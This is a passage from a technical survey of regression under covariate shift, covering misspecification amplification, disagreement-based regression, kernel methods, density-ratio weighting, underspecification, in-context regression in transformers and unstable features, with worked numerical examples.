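$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb 1\{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau\}\,\big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\big].$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.3. The two models differ by 0.39 on the lowest 4% of inputs and by only 0.1 on the rest, so the comparison uses only the lowest 4%, where the good model is far better. It excludes the other 96%, where the bad model's small advantage decided the result of ordinary training.

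The same reasoning works for larger classes. Wherever a model $f$ differs from $\bar f$ by at least $3\varepsilon$, it must be at least $2\varepsilon$ from the truth, because $\bar f$ is within $\varepsilon$. Its squared error there exceeds that of $\bar f$ by at least $4\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^2=3\varepsilon^2$. With unlimited data, no comparison favors another model over $\bar f$, so the method must return a model that does equally well. Such a model can differ from $\bar f$ by $3\varepsilon$ or more only on a negligible share of training inputs, and it is within $4\varepsilon$ of the truth on the rest. Because the density ratio is bounded, the exceptions are also a negligible share of test inputs.

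For a finite sample, the theorem gives, with high probability,

$$D_Q(\hat f) \le 17\varepsilon^2 + O\!\left(\frac{C\log|\mathcal F|}{n}\right).$$

The density ratio now affects only the part of the error that more data removes.

But the new guarantee improves on the worst case of ordinary training with unlimited data, $C\varepsilon^2$, only when $C$ is above 17. In the example it lowers the limit from 0.25 to 0.17. The method can also do much worse than $\bar f$. If the bad model missed by 0.39 on the rare inputs instead of 0.49, the two models would differ by less than 0.3 everywhere. The filter would then discard every example, and the method could return the bad model, which would have a test error of 0.15. A variant of the analysis lowers the constant from 17 to 10, but the other term in the guarantee then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. Amortila and colleagues don't know the best achievable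 constant.

The method needs no test data and no value for $C$, but the ideal threshold $\tau$ depends on $\varepsilon$, which analysts rarely know. Setting $\tau$ too high is safe but allows larger misses, up to $\tau+\varepsilon$. Amortila and colleagues prove that a procedure can choose from a list of thresholds, each double the last, and do essentially as well as with the smallest one that is at least $3\varepsilon$. Because the thresholds double, that one may be almost $6\varepsilon$, so the model may miss by up to $7\varepsilon$ instead of $4\varepsilon$.

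Computation is a more serious obstacle. The theorem covers classes with a finite number of models, and a direct search compares every pair. A linear model with ten coefficients and 100 possible values for each gives $10^{20}$ models and $10^{40}$ ordered pairs. Standard optimisation methods provide no obvious way to avoid this search, because the filter includes or excludes examples abruptly, which makes the objective neither smooth nor convex. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear tractable and leave a practical version to future work.

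A related problem in text generation suggests that error growth may be hard to avoid with an efficient algorithm. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies models that generate a sequence of $H$ tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. Each prediction depends on the tokens already generated, so an early error changes the later inputs. Suppose the best model in the class has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the true distribution of whole sequences. Standard training can return a model whose squared distance is of order $H\varepsilon^2$, up to the maximum possible distance. A method that solves a min-max problem keeps the squared distance within a constant factor of $\varepsilon^2$, but it is impractical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient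 algorithm can achieve a constant factor even for simple models that are linear in fixed features. Their setting differs from regression under covariate shift, so the proof doesn't rule out an efficient form of disagreement-based regression.

### Choosing the training inputs

An analyst who can choose where to collect data can sometimes limit amplification in advance for linear models. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, consider a true function within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function of $d$ features. They choose and weight the training inputs to keep the fitted prediction's variance low even at the input where it is highest. Weighted least squares then has an error of at most $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ at any input. For ten features, this bound is about $5.5\varepsilon$ and requires only about 50 distinct training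 inputs. The squared error is therefore at most $30\varepsilon^2$ on every test distribution, however large $C$ is.

The proof is short. Write the truth as $x^\top\theta+\Delta(x)$, with $|\Delta(x)|\le\varepsilon$, and let $G=E_P[XX^\top]$ be the matrix of average products of the features over the weighted training inputs. Without noise, least squares gives $\hat\theta-\theta=G^{-1}E_P[\Delta(X)X]$. At any input $x$, the resulting error in the prediction is

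$$|x^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)| \le \varepsilon\, E_P\big|x^\top G^{-1}X\big| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{x^\top G^{-1}x} \le \varepsilon\sqrt{2d}.$$

The last step holds because the chosen training inputs keep $x^\top G^{-1}x$ below $2d$ everywhere. Adding the gap of at most $\varepsilon$ between the linear part and the truth gives the result.

The factor $\sqrt d$ is hard to avoid. For some sets of possible inputs, keeping the error within a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ everywhere requires a number of training inputs that grows exponentially with $d$. Disagreement-based regression achieves a fixed multiple, but it needs data in proportion to $C$, which can be exponentially large in those cases. Lattimore and colleagues contrast this with the average squared error over the training distribution, which is only of order $\varepsilon^2+d/n$, so the dimension doesn't multiply the misspecification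 term $\varepsilon^2$.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, choose training inputs one at a time and try to make different errors cancel. Let $\bar f_Q$ be the best model in the class for the test distribution. Expanding the square gives

$$D_Q(\hat f) = E_Q\big[(\bar f_Q-f^*)^2\big] + E_Q\big[(\hat f-\bar f_Q)^2\big] + 2E_Q\big[(\bar f_Q-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f_Q)\big].$$

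The first term is the error of the best model in the class, which no choice of training data can change. The last term is negative if the trained model tends to depart from $\bar f_Q$ in the direction of the truth, an effect that Tang and colleagues call de-amplification. The last two terms sum to the regret, which can't be negative for any model in the class. De-amplification can therefore offset the error from imperfect training, but it can't bring the total below the error of the best model, which is large when the class is poor.

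Their selection rule scores each candidate input by multiplying three quantities: how much information the outcome should give about the model's parameters, how closely the chosen inputs would then match the test distribution, and how strongly the current model disagrees with a second model. They train the second model to fit the same data while making different predictions.

Tang and colleagues tested the rule on three misspecified problems: fitting a line to the curve $1+2x-0.5x^2$, locating the sources of a signal, and timing blood samples after a drug dose. In all three, the full rule had a lower test error than both random sampling from the test distribution and a standard method that optimizes only for information. In the signal and drug problems, it also produced the greatest mismatch between training and test inputs, so the size of the shift did not determine the error.

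These results support the rule more than the explanation for it. With a straight-line model, the normal equations for the best test line make the cancellation term exactly zero, so the gain in the line-fitting problem must have come from getting closer to that line. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how tight their theoretical bound is, and that the three parts of the rule interact, which makes its settings hard to choose.

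### Correlated inputs

In linear models, a small approximation error can also grow because the inputs are strongly correlated in training. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, write the outcome as

$$Y = \beta_0 + X^\top\beta + b(X) + \text{noise}, \qquad |b(X)|\le\delta.$$

Here $b$ is the part of the truth that the linear model leaves out, and $\delta$ has the same role as $\varepsilon$ above. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs and $\gamma^2$ its smallest eigenvalue, which is the smallest variance of any weighted sum of the inputs whose squared weights add up to 1. If two inputs nearly duplicate each other, their difference hardly varies, so $\gamma$ is close to zero.

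With unlimited data, the fitted slopes $\hat\beta$ satisfy

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\| \le \frac{\delta}{\gamma}.$$

To prove this, let $v=\hat\beta-\beta$. Least squares reproduces the linear part of the truth and then fits another linear function to $b$, so $v$ contains the slopes from regressing $b$ on the inputs. The fitted values of a regression can't vary more than the quantity it is fitted to, and the variance of $b$ is at most $\delta^2$. Therefore

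$$\gamma^2\|v\|^2 \le v^\top\Sigma v = \mathrm{Var}(X^\top v) \le \mathrm{Var}(b(X)) \le \delta^2,$$

and dividing by $\gamma^2$ and taking square roots gives the bound.

The intercept is off by $E[b(X)]-E[X]^\top v$. Shen and colleagues assume that inputs have length at most 1, which limits this error to $\delta+\delta/\gamma$ and the total error in the slopes and intercept to $2\delta/\gamma+\delta$. The bound on the slopes doesn't need that assumption. If the inputs are standardised, with mean 0 and variance 1, the intercept is off by at most $\delta$.

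Take two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.99 in training. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 1.99 and 0.01, so $\gamma=0.1$ and the slopes can be off by $10\delta$. In the worst direction, one slope is about $7.1\delta$ too high and the other about $7.1\delta$ too low. These errors nearly cancel as long as the two inputs move together. If their correlation in the test data is $\rho$, the slope errors add

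$$100(1-\rho)\,\delta^2$$

to the squared error. That is $\delta^2$ at a correlation of 0.99, $50\delta^2$ at 0.5 and $100\delta^2$ at 0. With $\delta=0.1$, the added error rises from 0.01 to 1, even though the linear part of the truth with its correct slopes would never miss by more than 0.1.

The bound is reached when $b$ is exactly linear on the training inputs. Suppose the difference between the two inputs takes only two values in training, and $b$ is $+\delta$ for one and $-\delta$ for the other. A line can pass through both points, so least squares fits $b$ exactly and leaves only noise in the training residuals. Less contrived inputs don't reduce the error much. If the inputs are normally distributed, the worst $b$ still adds about $64\delta^2$ at a test correlation of 0.

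The density ratio in that normal example has no upper limit, so the bound $C\varepsilon^2$ allows an infinite error. For linear models, a smaller ratio can replace $C$. It is the largest ratio, over all weighted sums of the inputs, of the sum's average square in the test data to its average square in training. With centred inputs, this ratio limits how much the error from wrong slopes can grow. It is 100 in the example and never exceeds $C$.

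The difference between the two ratios also affects whether a better method can avoid amplification. Amortila and colleagues apply their method, disagreement-based regression, to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from records of past decisions. The method avoids amplification if $C$ is bounded. If only the smaller ratio is bounded, earlier lower bounds imply that no method can always avoid it.

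An analyst can compute $\gamma$ from the training inputs alone, but a small value shows only that large errors are possible. If the same inputs stay correlated in the test data, the wrong slopes add little prediction error. Shen and colleagues propose reweighting the training examples to reduce the correlations, but reweighting makes the estimates more sensitive to noise.

### Worst cases and typical cases

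A linear model can be accurate on most inputs and very wrong on a few only if some combination of its inputs barely varies in training. Dong and Ma (2023), in *Toward $L_{\infty}$-recovery of Nonlinear Functions*, express this as an inequality. The largest gap between two linear functions is at most their root mean squared gap in training, multiplied by the length of the longest input and divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of $E_P[XX^\top]$. Flexible classes lack such a bound because they can contain "spiky" functions, which are close to zero almost everywhere but large in a small region. The bad model's error in the two-function example is such a spike.

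Dong and Ma find that spikes are rare among functions drawn at random. They study smooth random functions on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and split each into components of degree $k$, which vary faster as $k$ grows. For each component, they consider the ratio of its highest peak to its root mean square. In the worst case this ratio is at least of order $\min(d^{k/2},k^{d/2})$, but for random functions it is very likely to be at most of order $d\sqrt{\ln k}$. For $d=k=10$, ignoring constants, these bounds are 100,000 and about 15.

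This gives some reason to expect typical amplification to be far below the worst case. But a trained model's errors aren't drawn at random, because training searches the class for low average error. In the two-function example, training picks the bad model because its errors are concentrated in a small region.

The line fitted to $x^2$ is a milder case. The best line for the whole range has a maximum error of $\varepsilon = 1/8$, and the ordinary fit has a maximum error of 1/6. The squared error of the ordinary fit is therefore at most 1.8 times $\varepsilon^2$ on any test distribution within that range, while the general bound $C\varepsilon^2$ grows without limit as the test inputs become more concentrated. Amortila and colleagues leave open how common and how serious amplification is in practice.

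Worst-case bounds also don't show how often a bad test environment will occur. Divide the inputs of the two-function example into 25 equal windows and treat each as a possible test environment. The good model's squared distance from the truth is 0.01 in every window. The bad model's is 0.24 in one window and zero in the other 24, so its average is slightly lower than the good model's. An analyst who compared the models in five windows chosen at random would miss the window where the bad model errs four times out of five, and would conclude that the bad model was better.

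## Theory and tests of flexible models: does more capacity remove the problem?

Unlike a straight line, a quadratic can match $x^2$ exactly. With unlimited data, a quadratic fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 has no error in any of the ten windows. The natural response to misspecification is therefore to enlarge the model class until it contains the true function. Kernel regression is a good test of this approach because one formula covers both rigid and very flexible classes, and theorists have worked out its error under covariate shift in detail.

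A kernel $K(x,x')$ scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, $f(x)=\sum_i a_iK(x_i,x)$. Its most common form, kernel ridge regression, picks the function

$$\hat f_\lambda=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the class of functions that the kernel generates. The norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is typically larger for functions that vary sharply, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the method penalises a large norm. The kernel $1+xx'$ generates straight lines, and $(1+xx')^2$ generates quadratics. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2}$ generates a universal class, which means that its members can approximate any function with a finite average square as closely as we like.

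### When the class contains the truth

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, assume that the true average outcome $f^*$ belongs to $\mathcal H$ and that the density ratio is at most $C$. They also assume a bounded kernel and noise without heavy tails. If $\lambda$ is not too small, ordinary unweighted ridge regression then satisfies, with high probability,

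$$D_Q(\hat f_\lambda)\ \le\ 4\lambda C\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}^2+80\,\sigma^2C\,\frac{\log n}{n}\sum_{j}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda C}.$$

The first term is the bias from the penalty, and the second comes from noise of size $\sigma^2$. The $\mu_j$ are the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how freely the class can use progressively finer patterns. The sum is roughly the number of patterns with $\mu_j$ above $\lambda C$, so it acts as a count of parameters.

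If the eigenvalues fall like $1/j^2$, the best $\lambda$ gives an error of order $(\sigma^2C\log n/n)^{2/3}$. Ma and colleagues also prove that, for some pairs of training and test distributions, no method can do better than order $(\sigma^2C/n)^{2/3}$. A shift with $C=10$ therefore multiplies the error by about 4.6, and ten times as much data brings it back to its original level. More data can make up for the shift when the model class is well specified, as in the result of Ge and colleagues for models with a fixed number of parameters.

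The best penalty $\lambda$ depends on the shift and is proportional to $C^{-1/3}$, because the same $\lambda$ smooths more heavily where there are fewer examples. Keeping the $\lambda$ that is best without a shift makes the bound grow like $C$ instead of $C^{2/3}$. Choosing $\lambda$ well requires knowing an upper limit on the density ratio, but not the ratio itself.

Under covariate shift, a function class that contains the truth can still be too small. Ma and colleagues study a second method, which minimises the training error among all functions whose norm is at most that of the truth. Without a shift, this method does as well as ridge regression. But they construct problems in which $C$ grows like $n^{2/3}$ and the method's worst-case error never falls below a fixed level, while the error of ridge regression falls like $n^{-2/9}$. In their simulations of these problems, the norm of the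 ridge fit rises with $C$, well beyond the second method's limit. These shifts are extreme, since $n^{2/3}$ is 10,000 for a million examples. For a fixed $C$, their lower bound on the second method's error shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, later extended the ridge regression result from squared error to other losses, including those for classification and for predicting quantiles. Fan, Guo and Shi (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift*, proved that unweighted fitting is also optimal under bounded ratios for a family of methods that includes gradient descent with early stopping.

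### When the class does not contain the truth

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, drop the assumption that $f^*$ belongs to $\mathcal H$. Let $f_P$ and $f_Q$ be the members of $\mathcal H$ closest to the truth on the training and test distributions. The theorem assumes that both exist and are unique, that $f_P$ is smooth enough, that outcomes are bounded, and that the test distribution isn't too far from the training distribution (a bounded density ratio is sufficient). For unweighted ridge regression it then gives

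$$\|\hat f_\lambda-f_Q\|_Q\ \le\ (\text{a term that vanishes as } n\to\infty)\ +\ \|f_P-f_Q\|_Q,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_Q$ is the root mean square over test inputs. The last term doesn't depend on $n$. With the kernel $1+xx'$ and the truth $x^2$, its square is the regret of 0.0151 that the fitted line had in the last window. With correct importance weights, the method converges to $f_Q$ instead.

The last term is zero if $\mathcal H$ contains the truth or is universal. A class can be very flexible without meeting either condition. Gogolashvili and colleagues list several non-universal kernels, including polynomial kernels, kernels built from a fixed number of random features, and kernels that describe neural networks of finite width. They also list additive kernels, which sum a separate curve for each input, even though each curve can take any shape.

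The class of additive models has infinitely many parameters but cannot express an interaction, such as a long stay mattering more for older patients. For example, suppose two inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the true function is $x_1x_2$. The best additive model predicts zero everywhere, because the true function averages to zero over either input when the other is held fixed. Its mean squared error is 1/9, or about 0.11, but this rises to 0.82 if both inputs are between 0.9 and 1 in every test case. An additive model fitted to that corner would have an error below 0.000001.

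When the class $\mathcal H$ is universal, the truth can lie outside it and still be a limit of functions in it. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, study this milder kind of misspecification and prove that weighted kernel methods converge to the truth itself, at a rate that depends on the truth's smoothness, indexed by $r$. At $r=1/2$ the truth is just inside the class, and smaller values mean a rougher truth. With eigenvalues of order $1/j^2$, a favourable kernel and a bounded density ratio, their bound on the squared error is of order $n^{-2/3}$ at $r=1/2$. For a curve with a sudden jump, $r$ is just under 1/4 and the bound is close to $n^{-1/2}$. At $r=0.1$ it is close to $n^{-1/5}$. Cutting the bound to a tenth would take about 32, 100 and 100,000 times as much data in the three cases, respectively.

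The bias of a universal class disappears in the limit, but it can still matter at realistic sample sizes. Gogolashvili and colleagues show this in a simulation with a Gaussian kernel. The true function is $e^{-1/x^{2k}}$, which is a smooth dip for $k=1$ and almost a step from 0 to 1 at $x=1$ for $k=25$. Training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 0.5, and test inputs are normal with mean 1.5 and variance 0.3. About 8% of training inputs lie above the step, compared with 82% of test inputs. For the smooth curve, unweighted regression with the best penalty did slightly better than weighted regression. For the step, weighting helped, even though the class is universal and the two methods have the same limit. Weighting also clearly helped when they fitted straight lines to the smooth curve.

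Very flexible kernel methods also require a lot of computation. Exact kernel ridge regression takes time proportional to $n^3$, which is impractical beyond about 100,000 examples. In *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025) instead centre the kernels on a random subset of the training inputs, and prove that a large enough subset keeps the best known error rates under covariate shift.

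### Unbounded density ratios

The guarantee for unweighted regression assumes a finite $C$, a demanding condition that can fail even when the training and test distributions are almost the same. If the training inputs are normal with variance 0.9 and the test inputs are normal with variance 1, the density ratio grows without limit in the tails. Yet the average of the squared ratio over training inputs is only 1.006, where 1 would mean no shift.

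Ma and colleagues prove that weighted ridge regression can handle such cases if every weight above a threshold of order $\sqrt n$ is clipped. They assume that the average squared density ratio is finite and that the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded. The error then shrinks at nearly the optimal rate, with the average squared ratio in place of $C$. Fan and colleagues drop the condition on the eigenfunctions but require all moments of the ratio to be finite. Both analyses assume that the density ratio is known.

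Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, argue that correction is often unnecessary even when the ratio is unbounded. The test error is the training error weighted by $w(x)$, so it can be split at a threshold of $c\log n$:

$$E_Q\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]\ \le\ c\log n\; E_P\big[(\hat f-f^*)^2\big]+E_P\big[w\,(\hat f-f^*)^2\,\mathbb 1\{w>c\log n\}\big].$$

If large ratios are rare enough, the second term is negligible and the shift introduces only a factor of $\log n$. For example, if training inputs have density $e^{-x}$ and test inputs have density $xe^{-x}$, the ratio is $x$. With a million training examples and $c=2$, the threshold is about 28, and only about 3 in 100 billion test inputs exceed it. In some simulations, the uncorrected model did better than corrected models that used the true density ratio.

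This argument works only if the model class is flexible enough for its training error to go to zero. If $E_P[(\hat f-f^*)^2]$ instead levels off at a positive value, as it does when a straight line is fitted to a curve, multiplying it by $\log n$ gives a bound that grows with the sample size.

When weights are needed, they have to be estimated. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate how much more common an input is in the test data than in a mixture of training and test data. In an equal mixture this relative ratio can't exceed 2, which makes it easier to estimate. They then clip the estimate and convert it back to an ordinary density ratio. Clipping matters because the conversion magnifies errors. For example, relative ratios of 1.980 and 1.998 correspond to density ratios of 100 and 1,000.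 Their method achieves near-optimal rates for a range of smoothness levels, and the range widens as the number of unlabelled inputs grows relative to the labelled sample.

### Where training inputs are rare or absent

More parameters reduce approximation error but increase estimation error, and the increase is largest where training inputs are scarce. Suppose we fit $x^2$ by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and predicting the average training outcome in each bin. The noise variance is 0.01 and there are 10,000 training examples. The table gives the expected squared difference between the prediction and $x^2$ on test inputs between 0.9 and 1, assuming the training examples in that range are spread evenly over its bins.

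| Number of bins | 1,000 training examples between 0.9 and 1 | 50 training examples between 0.9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 |

Going from 10 bins to 50 reduces the error in both cases. Going from 50 to 100 reduces it only if the region is well covered, and otherwise nearly doubles it. Average error on held-out training data mostly reflects the common regions, so an analyst who uses it to pick the number of bins may choose too many for the rare one.

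If a region has no training examples, more capacity can't help, as in Ben-David's example of the 100th decimal digit. Suppose one patient in 1,000 at Hospital A has a rare condition, and the model fits a separate readmission rate for it. A training set of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including no one with the condition, and then every rate from 0% to 100% fits the data equally well. A quadratic and a Gaussian kernel can both fit $x^2$ closely between 0 and 1, but far outside that range the quadratic keeps rising while the kernel's prediction falls back to zero.

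Models that are equally accurate on held-out data can diverge on stress tests, which test them under changed conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification, which is different from misspecification.

The problem can arise even when the model class contains the true function. Suppose two standardised inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal for every training case, and the outcome is exactly $2x_1$. Any model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_1+w_2=2$ then predicts perfectly on the training data and on held-out cases from the same source. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. The last column gives the squared error if the two inputs become uncorrelated in the test data.

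| Starting weights | Weights after training | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The third model does worse at test time than always predicting zero, which would give a test error of 4. Nothing in the training distribution distinguishes the third model from the first.

Retraining from different random starting points can help distinguish misspecification from underspecification. With plenty of data, a line fitted to a curve comes out the same every time and fails in the same place, while underspecified models can fail in different places. But agreement between runs doesn't rule out underspecification, since a procedure that always starts from zero would return the same model every time, even if other models fit the training data equally well.

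Misspecification and underspecification also have different remedies. A larger model class can fix misspecification, but it usually worsens underspecification by adding more functions that fit the same data. Fixing underspecification requires either training inputs on which these functions disagree, such as cases where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, or outside knowledge of which function is right.

### Overparameterised models

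Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings fit the data exactly. According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, a 2021 analysis of such models by Tripuraneni and colleagues found that adding parameters could make the model more robust to covariate shift, in line with experiments on image classifiers. The analysis covered unweighted ridge regression on random features when the true relationship is linear.

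Gogolashvili and colleagues explain this by arguing that added capacity brings the model closer to being well specified. A class built from a fixed number of random features is misspecified, and each added feature lets it approximate the true function more closely, which brings $f_P$ and $f_Q$ closer together. On this account, extra parameters help when they express something the smaller class could not and the training inputs cover the region well enough to fit it. Adding more curves for single inputs would not help the additive model of $x_1x_2$, but adding one interaction term would remove its error. The explanation is plausible, but the kernel theorems don't prove it for deep networks, and the result of Tripuraneni and colleagues is for a true function that is linear.

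### Regression inside a prompt

Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, can learn a task from examples in their input while their parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Researchers study it by training small transformers on prompts that each contain a regression problem, given as pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_M,y_M)$ followed by a new input $x_{\text{new}}$ whose outcome the network must predict. The network learns a procedure for fitting models, and that procedure can itself be misspecified.

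Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analyse a simplified transformer with a single layer of linear attention. In each training prompt the outcomes are $y=w^\top x$, with new random coefficients $w$, and the inputs are normal with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$. They prove that, from suitable starting values, training on unlimited prompts of length $N$ leads to the procedure

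$$\hat y=x_{\text{new}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I.$$

For long training prompts, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$. Least squares has the same form but uses the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ over the current prompt in place of $\Gamma$. The transformer stores the covariance of its training inputs in its parameters and applies it to every prompt.

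As long as the inputs in the prompt have covariance $\Lambda$, this makes little difference. The average of $y_ix_i$ is then close to $\Lambda w$, and the prediction is close to the correct $x_{\text{new}}^\top w$. Even a change in the distribution of $x_{\text{new}}$ alone does no harm if the prompt is long. But if the prompt's inputs have covariance $c\Lambda$, the average is close to $c\Lambda w$, so

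$$\hat y\approx x_{\text{new}}^\top\Lambda^{-1}(c\Lambda w)=c\,x_{\text{new}}^\top w.$$

Doubling every input makes $c=4$, so the prediction is about four times too large. Its squared error is about $(c-1)^2=9$ times that of always predicting zero. A longer prompt doesn't help, because the stored matrix stays wrong. The relation between $x$ and $y$ is still linear and noise-free, so ordinary least squares on the same prompt would be exact once the prompt had as many independent examples as features.

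Zhang and colleagues also trained the layer on prompts with varying covariances, and proved that it still fails. The case of a single feature shows why. With long prompts, the layer stores one number $g$ and predicts $gc\,wx_{\text{new}}$, where $c$ is the variance of the prompt's inputs. No single $g$ is right for every $c$. If half the training prompts have $c=1$ and half have $c=4$, the best value is

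$$g=\frac{E[c^2]}{E[c^3]}=\frac{8.5}{32.5}\approx0.26.$$

The predictions are then about 5% too large when $c=4$ and 74% too small when $c=1$. Like the single readmission rate for two types of patient, $g$ is a compromise weighted towards the cases that contribute most to the training error.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger transformers with several layers and standard nonlinear attention were more robust to covariate shift, especially after training on prompts with varying covariances. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) also reports an improvement from varied training, in which the variance of each input was drawn at random between 0 and 2 for every prompt. One of its tests used a variance of 4, which is outside the training range.

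Without varied training, the results are mixed. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) tested a transformer on prompts whose inputs were between a third and three times their usual size. It partly handled inputs a third, half or twice the usual size, but not much larger ones. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), Garg and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers handled prompts whose inputs varied in only 10 randomly chosen directions. The transformers became less accurate when the inputs had more than 10 features and their variance was very uneven across directions.

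Both problems probably contribute to these results. A single linear layer is misspecified because it can't compute the inverse covariance of a new prompt, and varied training can't change that. A larger network may be able to compute it. But if every training prompt is long and has covariance $\Lambda$, storing $\Lambda^{-1}$ gives almost the same predictions as computing the inverse from each prompt, so training does little to favor computing it. The two methods give different predictions when the covariance varies across training prompts.

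## Simulations: linear models that rely on irrelevant features

A linear model that can't represent part of the true relation may give weight to an irrelevant input that correlates with the missing part. Suppose readmission risk is higher after both very short and very long stays, and a hospital marks such stays with a billing code. Given the length of stay, the code adds no information about the risk. But a straight line can't represent a U-shaped effect, so least squares puts weight on the code. At a hospital that uses the code for something else, that weight makes the predictions worse.

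The billing code is an unstable feature: an input that adds nothing once we know the relevant inputs, but whose correlation with them differs between environments. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, explain how ordinary training comes to rely on such features. They write the outcome as

$$Y = \beta_S S + g(S) + \varepsilon,$$

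where $S$ is a relevant input, $g(S)$ is the nonlinear part that the linear model omits, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The unstable feature $V$ doesn't appear in the formula, so its correct coefficient is zero. If only the joint distribution of $S$ and $V$ differs between environments, P(Y|X) stays the same and the change is a pure covariate shift.

### How the irrelevant feature gets its weight

Let $S$ and $V$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$ in the training data. With unlimited data, least squares makes the model's errors uncorrelated with both inputs. The fitted slopes $b_S$ and $b_V$ therefore satisfy

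$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,g) = (b_S-\beta_S) + r\,b_V, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(V,g) = r\,(b_S-\beta_S) + b_V,$$

and solving for the slope of $V$ gives

$$b_V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,g) - r\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,g)}{1-r^2}.$$

If the model omits nothing, $g$ is zero and so is $b_V$, however strongly $V$ and $S$ are correlated. If $V$ is uncorrelated with $S$, any covariance between $V$ and the omitted term $g$ gives $V$ a nonzero slope. *Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) states this case as a proposition. By the same formula, $V$ can also have a nonzero slope when it is uncorrelated with $g$, if it is correlated with $S$ and $S$ is correlated with $g$.

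For example, let $S$ be standard normal and $Y = S + S^2$, without noise. Let $V$ have mean 0, variance 1, no correlation with $S$, and correlation $a$ with $S^2$. Since $S^2$ has variance 2, the slope of $V$ is $\sqrt2\,a$. The slope of $S$ is 1 and the intercept is 1. If the correlation between $V$ and $S^2$ is $a'$ in the test data, the mean squared error is

$$E\big[(S^2-1-\sqrt2\,a\,V)^2\big] = 2 - 4aa' + 2a^2.$$

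With $a = 0.8$ in training, the slope of $V$ is 1.13 and the errors are:

| Correlation of $V$ with $S^2$ in the test data | Model with $V$ | Model without $V$ | Best linear model for that environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 0 | 3.28 | 2 | 2.00 |
| −0.8 | 5.84 | 2 | 0.72 |

On held-out data from the training environment, the model with $V$ looks almost three times as accurate as the model without it. It remains more accurate as long as the test correlation is above 0.4, half the training value. An analyst who expects only mild shifts therefore has a good reason to keep $V$, but at a correlation of −0.8 the model with $V$ has a regret of 5.12.

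Leaving $V$ out makes the error constant across these environments, but the model is still misspecified. Its error of 2 comes from fitting a line to a curve, and it stays constant only while the distribution of $S$ does. If the mean of $S$ moves from 0 to 1 with the same variance, the error rises from 2 to 7, and removing irrelevant inputs can't prevent this.

### Weighting the inputs into independence

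An analyst who doesn't know which inputs are unstable can't drop them. Several methods instead weight the training examples to make all inputs independent of one another, then fit a linear model by weighted least squares. Unlike importance weighting, these methods need no data from the test distribution.

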